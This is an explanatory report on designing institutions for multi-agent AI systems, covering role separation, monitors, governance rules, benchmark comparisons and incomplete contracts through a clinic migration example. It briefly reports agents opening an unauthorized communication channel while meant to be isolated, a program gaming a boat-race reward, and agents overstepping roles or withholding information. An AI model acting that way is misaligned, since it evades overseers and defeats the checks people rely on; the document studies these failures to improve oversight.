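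Marsden and colleagues cite two older experiments that help show which outcomes outside rules can and can't secure. Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders in a double auction with programs that bid at random, and the market remained nearly as efficient. In GovSim, a simulated fishery that language-model agents share, outcomes were much worse with weaker models. Marsden and colleagues explain that GovSim's rules don't enforce the outcomes it measures, so those outcomes depend on how the agents choose to behave.

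Their results come from one simulated world that they designed themselves. They ran each combination of conditions in the second set only three times, and the only language model they tested in that set worked at one speed. Other researchers can't yet rerun the experiments because the company hasn't released the software. It is also unknown whether the separation would hold if the rules and the minds changed at the same time.

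The most serious limit is that no agent had a reason to look for a way around the rules. Capable agents sometimes find one. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) cites a July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents, which were meant to work in isolation, found an unauthorized way to communicate.

Unlike the clinic's evaluator, the settlement's software could also compare every claim with a complete and correct record of the simulated world.

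### Who proposes, evaluates, decides and acts

Software can enforce a plan's limits, but somebody still has to choose the plan. Eric Drexler, writing from the University of Oxford, proposes an "open agency" model that divides this work. Several models propose plans, others criticize and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay by Drexler, adds that decision-makers compare the alternatives and choose between them. For the clinic, the division could look like this:

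| Function | Who performs it | Limit on its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Three models, each of which drafts a migration plan | They can't start work |
| Evaluating | Other models, which compare the plans for cost and risk | They can advise but not choose |
| Deciding | The clinic's manager | The manager can't waive the rules that protect patient data |
| Acting | Workers, which migrate a few hundred records at a time | They can't change the plan or the budget |
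| Monitoring | A separate program, which reports problems to the manager | It can pause work but not redirect it |

Drexler contrasts an open agency with a single agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. In an open agency, people supply the goals, and most plans are thrown away. Another program has to be able to read a plan before anyone can carry it out, so a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Because each task is limited, an agent also has less reason to gather power for later. Drexler accepts that a single agent is efficient and harmless enough for narrow jobs such as playing a board game.

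Drexler's design defines roles without specifying which systems fill them, so one very capable model could fill them all. This makes the design practical but makes it harder to claim that the criticism is independent. Drexler relies on "diverse" critics and monitors, but even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

A commenter on *the open agency model* warns that even if every component is well aligned, the whole can drift towards something nobody wants, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. Drexler argues that planning models will respond to a new goal as readily as to any other prompt. The commenter replies that organizations can be very hard to redirect, and that researchers need to examine each design for this.

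Neither side offers experimental evidence. Experiments with a separate evaluator support one part of Drexler's model. But they measure whether the work improves, and his main argument is that separate roles make powerful systems easier to control.

### Three levels of rules

Dividing authority raises the question of who may change the division. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, distinguished three levels of rules. In the clinic's organization, they could be as follows:

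| Level | What it settles | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | What agents may do from day to day | Workers may not delete patient data without a person's approval |
| Collective choice | Who may change the operational rules, and how | The manager may change them after consulting the receptionists |
| Constitutional | Who may change that procedure | Only the clinic's owners may give or withdraw the manager's powers |

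The levels protect the clinic only if agents can't change the rules at levels above their own. A worker that can edit the file listing its permissions can remove any operational rule, however reliably the software enforces the file. The clinic should keep that file in a system its workers can't write to and log every change to it.

Ostrom also identified eight features of communities whose shared resources lasted. As *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists them, such communities have:

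- clear boundaries on the resource and on who may use it
- rules that fit local conditions
- a say in changing the rules for those who live under them
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that depend on how serious the violation was
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside authorities that respect the community's right to govern itself
- several layers of governance where the resource is part of a larger system

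*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* notes that Pitt and colleagues turned Ostrom's principles into formal rules for software agents in 2012. Their work shows that programmers can implement the principles, but not that the principles suit language models. *Governance by Design* (2026) objects that Ostrom's communities had stable shared values, which AI agents may lack.

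The third principle is the hardest to transfer, because workers who get a say in the rules that restrain them may vote to relax them. At the clinic, patients and receptionists suffer when a rule fails, so they should have a say instead of the workers. A worker can still report that a rule makes its task impossible, as long as someone else decides what to do about it.

Some researchers do let agents make rules, in simulations where mistakes are harmless. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a version of the GovSim fishery. In each round they choose their catches, discuss possible laws and write them as short Python programs. Software tests the proposals, the agents vote on the valid ones, and the laws they pass stay in force in later rounds. In one setting, the fishery can barely support all five agents, and in another,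 fishing alone can't support them all.

The agents in this experiment control the operational rules, while its designers control the higher levels, including what a law may change, how voting works and what voters see. *PAVE* summarizes another version of GovSim, in which agents elected a leader and voted on policies. Groups with elected leaders survived longer and were better off than groups without them. This doesn't show that agents can govern their own safety rules, because the agents had to protect a shared supply of fish, not an outsider's interests.

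### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg draws on Ostrom and on research into how scientists correct each other's mistakes to propose seven principles for institutions of AI agents. The running example is a scientific journal in which agents write and review the papers. Törnberg presents the principles as proposals that still need testing on agents, and reports no tests. Experiments by other researchers cover parts of them:

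| Principle | Example of a rule | Closest experiments on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Tests of sanctions on free riders, with opposite results for different models |
| Accountable authority that others can contest | Editors keep their position only while their record is good, and authors can appeal | Elected leaders in GovSim, but no test of appeals |
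| Separate functions | One process judges whether a finding is sound, and another judges how much attention it deserves | Separate evaluators improved coding agents' results, as Zhang and colleagues found |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers from different operators give their verdicts before seeing each other's | A plain vote beat debate in Choi and colleagues' experiments |
| Criticism and correction | The journal rewards replications and marks findings that later work undermines | Evaluators that return faults to a worker, but only within one task |
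| Human direction | People set research goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | No direct test, though people who reviewed agents' work in Kim and colleagues' sessions nearly always approved it |
| Learning and adaptation | Operators compare rules on similar groups of agents and revise them | Agents wrote and changed their own laws in GovSim |

Researchers have therefore tested parts of most of the principles, usually on short tasks or in games, but not the complete rules that Törnberg proposes. The third and fourth principles have the best support, while the sixth, which matters most for safety, has almost none.

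Törnberg also describes how each rule could backfire. Agents that have to review papers before they can publish may write superficial reviews or trade favourable ones. Promotion based on past performance can leave power with a few established editors, and appeals can repeat the original bias unless the people or agents who hear them are independent. Rules that work well separately may interfere with each other.

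As an illustration, Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that applies the first five principles. The journal keeps its rules in a file that programs can read and publishes a log of activities and decisions. Reviews and papers count towards the record of the person or company that operates the agent, because an operator can copy or replace the agent itself. Törnberg also runs the journal and has not yet reported any results from it.

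Agents make such rules easier to test than they would be among people, because a researcher can give identical groups different rules. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changes to the rules altered the collective outcome even though the agents' preferences, identities and payoff instructions stayed the same. Xian and colleagues express the basic test as an inequality. A rule H is better than a baseline rule H₀ if

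E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

where S is the system, R is a measure of its performance, and E is the average over a set of tasks.

Törnberg wants researchers to measure what a group can do separately from whether it stays within the limits people set, since a rule can make a group more capable but less likely to stay within those limits. The clinic could use the share of safe migrations as R and separately count attempts to write to the old database. It should also compare a new rule with a better model, because either might fix the same problem. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) compares each rule change with a matching increase in capability.

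### Institutions that people have never used

All these principles come from human institutions, and agents differ from people in ways that could make other arrangements possible. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) argues that markets, auctions and contracts are only a sample of the possible institutions, all developed by humans. A human contractor's lasting identity, skills, duty to do the work and right to payment all belong to one person, but a designer can separate them in agents. For example, a company can copy an agent's skill without copying its bank balance or past commitments.

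To search for new arrangements, Gurney and Morstatter describe each institution by a set of features, such as who holds which rights, what information reaches whom, and which facts persist. Familiar institutions occupy some combinations of these features, and researchers can explore the gaps between them. They give three possible rules for what happens when someone copies an agent's planning skill:

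| Arrangement | Status of the copy | Who has to do the task | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | A new, independent supplier | The copy | The copy |
| Licence | Extra capacity, with no new participant | A temporary agent without an account | The owner of the original skill |
| Succession | A successor that inherits commitments but no money | The original and its copies jointly | Whichever of them does the task |

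Gurney and Morstatter ran all three arrangements in a simulation in which 16 providers and 16 copies carried out 64 route-planning tasks for eight customers. Every task succeeded, with the same routes and completion times under each arrangement, but the market and succession arrangements ended with 40 economic participants and the licence arrangement ended with 24. In a limited search, they found no full human equivalent of the succession arrangement.

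Nothing went wrong in the simulation, so it can't show which arrangement is best. If a copied worker lost the clinic's phone notes, the clinic would have a claim in the market against a new supplier that might have no money. Under the licence, the duty would belong to a temporary agent that no longer exists, unless the contract made the owner liable. Under succession, the clinic might be able to ask the original or another copy to finish the job, but they might all make the same mistake.

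There are also good reasons to expect familiar institutions to return. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that people separate planning, deciding, acting and review because large, risky tasks call for it, which would apply to agents as well. Gurney and Morstatter accept that a search might keep leading back to known institutions. They say this would be the first evidence from a search that human institutions took their form for reasons deeper than human limitations. Computing time and access also remain scarce even if a company can copy agents cheaply, so agents will still need some way to share them.

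Each argument is plausible, but for different institutions. Separate evaluators will probably remain, because they help with language models' work as well as people's. Reputation is more likely to be replaced, because it depends on a lasting identity. Nobody has yet done the search that could settle the matter. It would have to include tasks that fail, because the three arrangements for copying differ most when someone has to correct a failure.

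## How agent organizations compare with single agents in controlled tests

Rules and institutions for agents matter to the clinic only if it uses several agents, and one capable agent might do the whole migration just as well for less money. Finding out requires a controlled test that compares a single agent with a group over many tasks, with equal resources. Anthropic's web-application test ran each only once, which isn't enough to show which is better.

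Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT ran the largest such test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tried five architectures on six sets of tasks with up to nine models, for a total of 260 configurations. The figures here come from the revised version of the paper.

### Five arrangements of the same models

| Architecture | How it works | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
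| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and another step joins their answers together without comparing them | 11.4 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator divides the task among three agents, checks what they return and combines it, for up to five rounds | 27.7 |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate their answers for three rounds and then agree on one | 26.1 |
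| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that can also message each other | 44.3 |

The orchestrator plans the work and checks it, so it fills the roles of both planner and evaluator. The results varied enormously between task sets:

| Task set | Single agent's score | Best organization | Worst organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
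| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

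These changes are percentages of the single agent's score. The 80.8% gain on financial questions is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70.0% loss in PlanCraft is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all task sets and organizations was −0.3%.

The agents' records suggest why the two extremes differ. On a financial question, one agent could follow regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on the business. A lone agent had to research these one after another and covered less. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The centralized organization gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. It then used much of its budget on messages between the agents.

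It is unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues state that all systems had the same total of reasoning tokens, averaging about 4,800 per task. They also report that the single agent and the centralized organization succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but that the single agent had three times as many successes per thousand tokens. These statements can't all be true. If the organizations did use more tokens, the results where they did worse than the single agent are more convincing than the results where they did better.

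### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 260 results to see what predicts success. In that model, the direct effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from its average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, extra agents are predicted to do more harm than good. This makes sense, since a strong agent leaves fewer errors for others to fix, while the cost of coordination stays the same.

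On software repairs and command-line tasks, the 45% threshold correctly predicted whether any organization would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 pairings of model and task set. The single agent scored below 45% in nine pairings, and at least one organization beat it in each. In the other seven, an organization won only once, when a GPT-5 organization completed 14 of 20 repairs and the single agent completed 13. But each pairing had only 20 tasks, three of the nine gains were of a single task, and testing four organizations against one agent made it more likely that at least one would win by chance.

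Kim and colleagues call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but their own checks support a weaker claim. After they accounted for correlation between results from the same task set, the coefficient for the declining benefit (−0.236) was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The single agent's success rate still predicted the organizations' success, but this shows only that tasks one agent does well also tend to go well for several. The averages also include exceptions to the threshold. On Workbench, the single agent scored well above 45% and the decentralized organization still did slightly better, while on Terminal-Bench the single agent scored well below 45% and three of the four organizations did worse than it did.

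The statistical model accounts for about 37% of the variation in success in held-out results (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so the detailed coordination measures add very little. The full version correctly predicted the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases from the same task sets.

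The predictions were less accurate for newer models. The hybrid organization was predicted to be best at web research for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but it wasn't the best for any of them. Each model still did better in another organization than alone. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. But on software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash scored 80% alone, and no organization scored higher.

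Combining strong and weak models brought little benefit. On web research, seven mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model, while six mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher. In all three pairs that could be compared directly, the mixed team did better when the workers, rather than the orchestrator, used the stronger model.

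### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator that checks the work. These factors can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks and no organization could fail 17 times as often.

The researchers estimated the extra computational work that coordination failures cause. They based the estimate on the tokens in the records of the agents' work, not on its results, and set the single agent at 1. On this trace-level measure, the decentralized organization scored 7.8 and the hybrid 5.1.

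The paper's outcome-level measure, an organization's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent failed on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

Central checking probably helps, because the centralized organization succeeded on 46.3% of tasks and the independent agents on 37.0%. But the trace-level figure didn't predict success once the statistical model included the other measures (p = 0.658). Each architecture has only one value for this figure, so its effect is hard to separate from the architectures' other differences.

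### Equal budgets for reasoning

A cleaner comparison of budgets comes from Tran and Kiela, whose *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* also gives a theoretical reason to expect no gain. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a lone agent can read, and M the messages that the agents in an organization pass on. The agents write M using only C, so M can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

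I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality implies that a perfect reader of C would make no more mistakes than a perfect reader of M. Real models, however, can lose track of what matters in a long or confusing text, so a good summary from another agent may still help them. The inequality also leaves out new evidence, such as a test result, but a single agent with the same tools could collect that too.

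Tran and Kiela tested this with four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. They set the same limit on reasoning tokens for a single agent and for five kinds of organization. The table shows average accuracy:

| Token limit | Single agent | Best of the five organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
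| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Organizations outperformed single agents only when limited to 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning, and nearly matched them at the highest limits. In another test, with several versions of Gemini and no token limit, a single agent generally did as well as or slightly better than an organization whose agents worked in sequence.

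The single agent still outperformed the sequential organization when 30% of the tokens in its text were replaced with random ones, but the organization was clearly better when 70% were replaced. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not put the organization ahead.

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 124 of the 1,175 questions only when working as a single agent and 72 only when working as a sequential organization. The organization considered about twice as many names and other candidates as the single agent, which sometimes led it to the right answer but more often led it away from the question. These were all text questions answered without tools, so the results may not apply to long jobs like the clinic's.

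### Which failures a contract could prevent

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven multi-agent systems that failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts read 150 records of the systems' work and identified 14 types of failure. A language model then labelled 1,642 records, and its labels agreed well with the experts'. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or models of similar age.

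Cemri and colleagues put 44.2% of failures down to system design. For the other types, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives shares that it attributes to its own agents, but its figures match those of Cemri and colleagues wherever the two overlap, so they are probably the same data. The table regroups all 14 types by the most likely remedy, with two of the shares worked out by subtraction:

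| Likely remedy | Types of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Clear terms and checks in a contract | Not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring a requirement (11.8%), checking too little (8.2%), stopping early (6.2%), overstepping a role (1.5%) | 40.1% |
| A lasting record of progress | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), losing earlier conversation (2.8%) | 18.5% |
| Better communication between agents | Not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) | 11.7% |
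| A better model or evaluator | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), approving wrong work (9.1%), drifting off the task (7.4%) | 29.7% |

Better contracts might therefore prevent up to about 40% of these failures. That estimate is optimistic, because agents that ignored a requirement had usually already received it in writing. Compliance also needs to be checked. *Maat* (2026) proposes using ordinary programs to run such checks whenever one agent hands work to another. Checking the format alone can help with weak models. In *MASLab* (2025), badly formatted output caused 22% to 57% of failures in one organization that ran on a small model.

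Some failures require changing which agent has authority. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing the product chief could end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, which contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success.

The 11.7% for communication probably understates the harm that coordination does. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents had worked on a problem over several rounds. In most of them, the agents failed to correct a mistake or agreed on a wrong answer, and many of the failures began only after the agents saw each other's answers. Sometimes the group dropped a correct answer that only a minority supported. The organization needs a rule that agents keep minority answers and check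 them before finishing, because a contract that describes the deliverable can't prevent this.

The shares of each failure type would also differ in other settings. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that 39 of 50 failures sampled from software projects on GitHub didn't fit any of the 14 types. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise when agents work for different owners or keep private information, such as never discovering that another agent has the skill they need. The clinic could face this problem if it hires workers from several companies.

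### A team of rivals

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe an organization that relies heavily on rejecting work. Their company, Isotopes AI, uses more than 50 agents to analyse financial data. A planner writes a plan with acceptance criteria, and no work starts until the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run code and submit the results to critics, which use models from different providers than the agents that write the code.

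One critic reviews code, another reviews charts and a third reviews the finished output. Each can veto the work it reviews, and no majority can overrule it. Rejected work goes back to the team that produced it. If the team keeps failing, the user has to help make a new plan.

The company claims that its critics intercept over 90% of errors before users see them. The figure comes from 522 customer sessions:

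| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Neither the critics nor the user objected | 130 |
| The code critic objected, and the user didn't reject the final result | 337 |
| The chart critic objected, and the user didn't reject the final result | 7 |
| The output critic objected, and the user didn't reject the final result | 7 |
| The user rejected the result | 41 |

The first four rows add up to 481 sessions, or 92.1%. But 130 of these had no known error to intercept. Without them, the critics rescued 351 of 392 sessions, or 89.5%.

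A bigger problem is that nobody independently checked whether the rejected drafts were wrong or the final results right. If a critic rejected good work, the session counts as an intercepted error, and if a user overlooked a wrong figure, the session counts as a success. The 92.1% is therefore the share of sessions where the user didn't reject the result, which could be quite different from the share with a correct result.

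Repeat attempts accounted for 38.6% of spending on the 392 sessions, which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues give as the cost of this checking. But the repeats added 63% to the cost of the first attempts.

The only single-agent baseline used one task, reconciling nine invoices with an expense report to find a $40 discrepancy. A single agent running on an unnamed frontier model found it in 6 of 10 runs and was confident every time. The organization found it in 18 of 20. Asking the single agent to verify its work made its results worse, because it abandoned the correct answer in 3 of 5 runs.

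With so few runs, the difference between the single agent's 6 of 10 and the organization's 18 of 20 could be due to chance. The organization took 4.2 minutes per run, while the single agent took one or two. A majority vote over three single-agent runs would have been right about 65% of the time, assuming independent errors, so more attempts alone might not have closed the gap. The researchers didn't test this or match the two systems' spending.

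### Tasks that suit an organization

The best sign that an organization will help is that agents can do large parts of the task without waiting for each other. The Finance Agent and PlanCraft task sets score almost the same on Kim and colleagues' complexity scale (0.41 and 0.42), yet organizations did very well on Finance Agent and very badly on PlanCraft. The researchers attribute this to how easily each task divides, but they proposed that explanation after seeing the results. Only one of their six task sets showed a large gain, so the explanation still needs testing on new tasks.

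A single agent's success rate helps predict whether an organization will do better, but mainly at the extremes. An organization can add little when one agent nearly always succeeds, but a low score doesn't guarantee a gain, as Terminal-Bench shows. The number of tools is a less certain guide. Kim and colleagues suggest that organizations struggle when a task involves many tools, but the effect was no longer significant after they accounted for some results being related. A debating organization did slightly better than the single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while the centralized one did much worse on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

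An organization may do better than a single agent when information is badly corrupted, as it did in the tests by Tran and Kiela. It may also do better on work that is easier to check than to do, such as the coding tasks on which Zhang and colleagues tested separate evaluators. All these comparisons score the finished work, so they don't show whether organizations behave as ethically as single agents.

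Much of the clinic's migration has to happen in order, because a worker can't copy the records until somebody has matched the fields. One worker with a separate evaluator therefore looks more promising than a team that debates every step, though a second worker could build most of the booking page at the same time. The clinic can test this on a few hundred records. It would give a single agent and the organization the same budget, run each several times, and have a receptionist check the results without knowing which system produced them.

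## What contracts leave out in open-world tasks

The receptionist who judges that trial may find a fault that the contract's criteria don't cover. The clinic can add a criterion for that fault and still miss the next fault, because nobody can list in advance everything the staff rely on. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete.

### Why nobody writes a complete contract

A complete contract would specify what each party must do, and what it gets in return, in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why economists and lawyers consider this unachievable. They give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side expects delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

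They collect several reasons for such gaps, and the clinic could run into all of these:

| Reason for the gap | How it could arise at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of the situation | The manager forgets a feature of the old software that only the receptionists use |
| Writing the term costs too much | The planner doesn't define each of the receptionists' abbreviations |
| Nobody can describe or verify the condition | Staff want the new screen to be "easy to take in during a call" |
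| The parties expect to know more later | The manager wants to see the new system before deciding what to do with cancelled appointments |
| One party gains by keeping quiet | A worker from outside knows that the new system cuts off long notes, but fears that the clinic would then offer less |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same reasons apply to an AI system's reward function, so a faulty reward is a normal result of design and not just of carelessness. OpenAI once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models. A complete contract for a model would have to define the right action and reward for every possible input and output, and there are far too many to list.

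### Who decides when the contract is silent

Since gaps are unavoidable, somebody needs the authority to decide what happens in them. In the economic theory of Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1988), the owner of an asset decides how to use it when no contract specifies this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarize the result: the parties earn the most together when the asset belongs to whichever of them makes the more important decisions that a contract can't cover. For example, a bakery's delivery driver should own the van if deliveries depend mostly on how well the driver looks after it, but the bakery should own it if they depend mostly on how the bakery plans its orders.

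When the agent's decisions matter most, the theory's solution is to sell the whole business to the agent, who then bears every consequence of those decisions. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to give it all of its owner's interests instead of a reward for one task. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognize, this is the alignment problem. They suggest a partial version, in which a program that labels photographs for a social network is also scored on the network's size or its bad publicity. The clinic could likewise score its worker on patients' complaints over the following month. By then the worker may no longer exist, in which case the score could only help the clinic choose its next one.

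Dividing the authority by subject is more practical. The worker knows more about converting dates, so it can decide how to do that. The receptionists know why a note matters, so the manager should decide with them whether to keep it. The contract could instead give the manager every decision it doesn't cover, which would take one sentence to write.

That clause protects the clinic only if the questions reach the manager. Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. If the worker drops a field without telling anyone, the manager still has formal authority, but the worker has made the decision.

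Aghion and Tirole also found a drawback to well-informed managers. An agent that expects its manager to overrule it has less reason to learn about the job, so a manager can sometimes gain by staying uninformed. This would be a poor strategy for the clinic, because an uninformed manager couldn't protect the patients, and because the result concerns agents that want to get their own way, which may not describe a language model.

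### How rewards distort effort

Gaps in a contract do more damage when the contract strongly rewards the measured part of the job. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that such a reward can draw effort away from work that can't be measured, and that a weaker reward may then be better. In their example, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report it, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary avoids this distortion. Baker and colleagues (1994) give the example of a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

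A small calculation shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between m hours of matching fields, which the evaluator measures, and u hours of finding out how the staff use the old records, which it doesn't. Suppose also that the value to the clinic, in dollars, is

200√m + 200√u

An even split of the ten hours is worth $894. If the worker is paid only for what the evaluator measures, it spends all ten hours on matching fields, which is worth $632. With fixed pay, five hours split evenly would also be worth $632. Fixed pay would therefore leave the clinic worse off only if it cut the worker's effort by more than half.

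The calculation assumes that a worker on fixed pay will divide its time as the clinic wants. An AI worker may not care about pay, but its training rewarded some kinds of success, and its evaluator sends back a list of failed criteria. A worker with a limited token budget is likely to spend its remaining tokens on fixing those criteria. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point about self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for letting other drivers merge. The designer may have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly so that the car makes room for others.

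### The terms that people leave unwritten

Contracts between people work fairly well despite their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with a case from earlier research on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward doesn't depend on it, while a person hired on the same terms would walk around it.

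The person's contract doesn't cover vases either, but law and custom add terms to it. If she damaged one, she might have to pay for it or lose future work, and she would probably feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the contract, so they can leave much unwritten.

A fixed list of such norms wouldn't be enough for a robot, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment for injured patients and time is short, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system has to learn to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and count that condemnation against those actions.

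They wrote this in 2018, before developers built agents on large language models. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can probably predict that people want the vase left standing. It is much less likely to predict the habits of one reception desk, because nobody has written about them.

### How the clinic loses its notes

Suppose the clinic signs the contract with the six acceptance criteria, and the evaluator correctly finds that the work meets all six. Every note in the old database appears on the new screen. But the old software let receptionists attach pop-up warnings to patients, and it kept these warnings in a file on the reception computer, outside the database. The receptionists had put many of their notes about phoning in these warnings, because a pop-up was hard to miss. When the clinic gets rid of the old computer, it loses those notes. A few weeks later, someone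 phones a patient who had asked the clinic not to call them at home.

None of the agents broke the contract. The planner inspected the database and wrote criteria for what it found, and the worker copied everything the criteria covered. The evaluator wrote its own comparison program, as agreed, but compared the new system with a copy of the same database. A second evaluator with the same criteria would have approved the work too.

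This evaluator accepts migrations equally often whether or not they keep the pop-up warnings, so its approval is not evidence that the warnings survived. This would be true even if the evaluator made no errors on the stated criteria.

Omissions also limit how reliable the organization can become. Let u now be the share of jobs in which the contract omits something the user needs, and let r be the chance that the worker gets it right anyway. If r doesn't depend on how well the worker meets the other criteria, then even with a perfect evaluator and unlimited retries, reliability can't exceed

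1 − u(1 − r)

If the contract omits something in 10% of jobs and the worker gets it right in half of those, at most 95% of jobs can succeed. To raise that limit, someone has to bring in information from outside the plan. For example, the evaluator could ask a receptionist to show it what she looks at before she phones a patient.

### Code that passes its tests and still isn't wanted

Software projects offer a way to measure the gap between passing checks and being useful, because the maintainers who look after a project's code decide whether to merge each proposed change, or pull request (PR). In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 PRs that AI agents had written for the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

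The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written a change. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed. They rejected some for poor style and others for breaking different parts of the program or failing to fix the reported problem. So the tests missed ordinary errors as well as violations of unstated standards.

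METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The gap seemed to widen over time, but when METR counted only the models that were state of the art when released, it widened less than half as fast and the trend was no longer statistically significant.

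METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, shows how much work closing the gap can take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 changes that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task.

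OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can also make the opposite error and reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for this error among changes that had failed the tests and found it in only one of 27 tasks.

Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect measure of usefulness too. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) studied 387 AI-written changes to build files, which control how a program is assembled, and found that developers had merged 61% of them, most right after the automatic checks passed and without further edits. The work may have been good, or nobody may have reviewed it closely.

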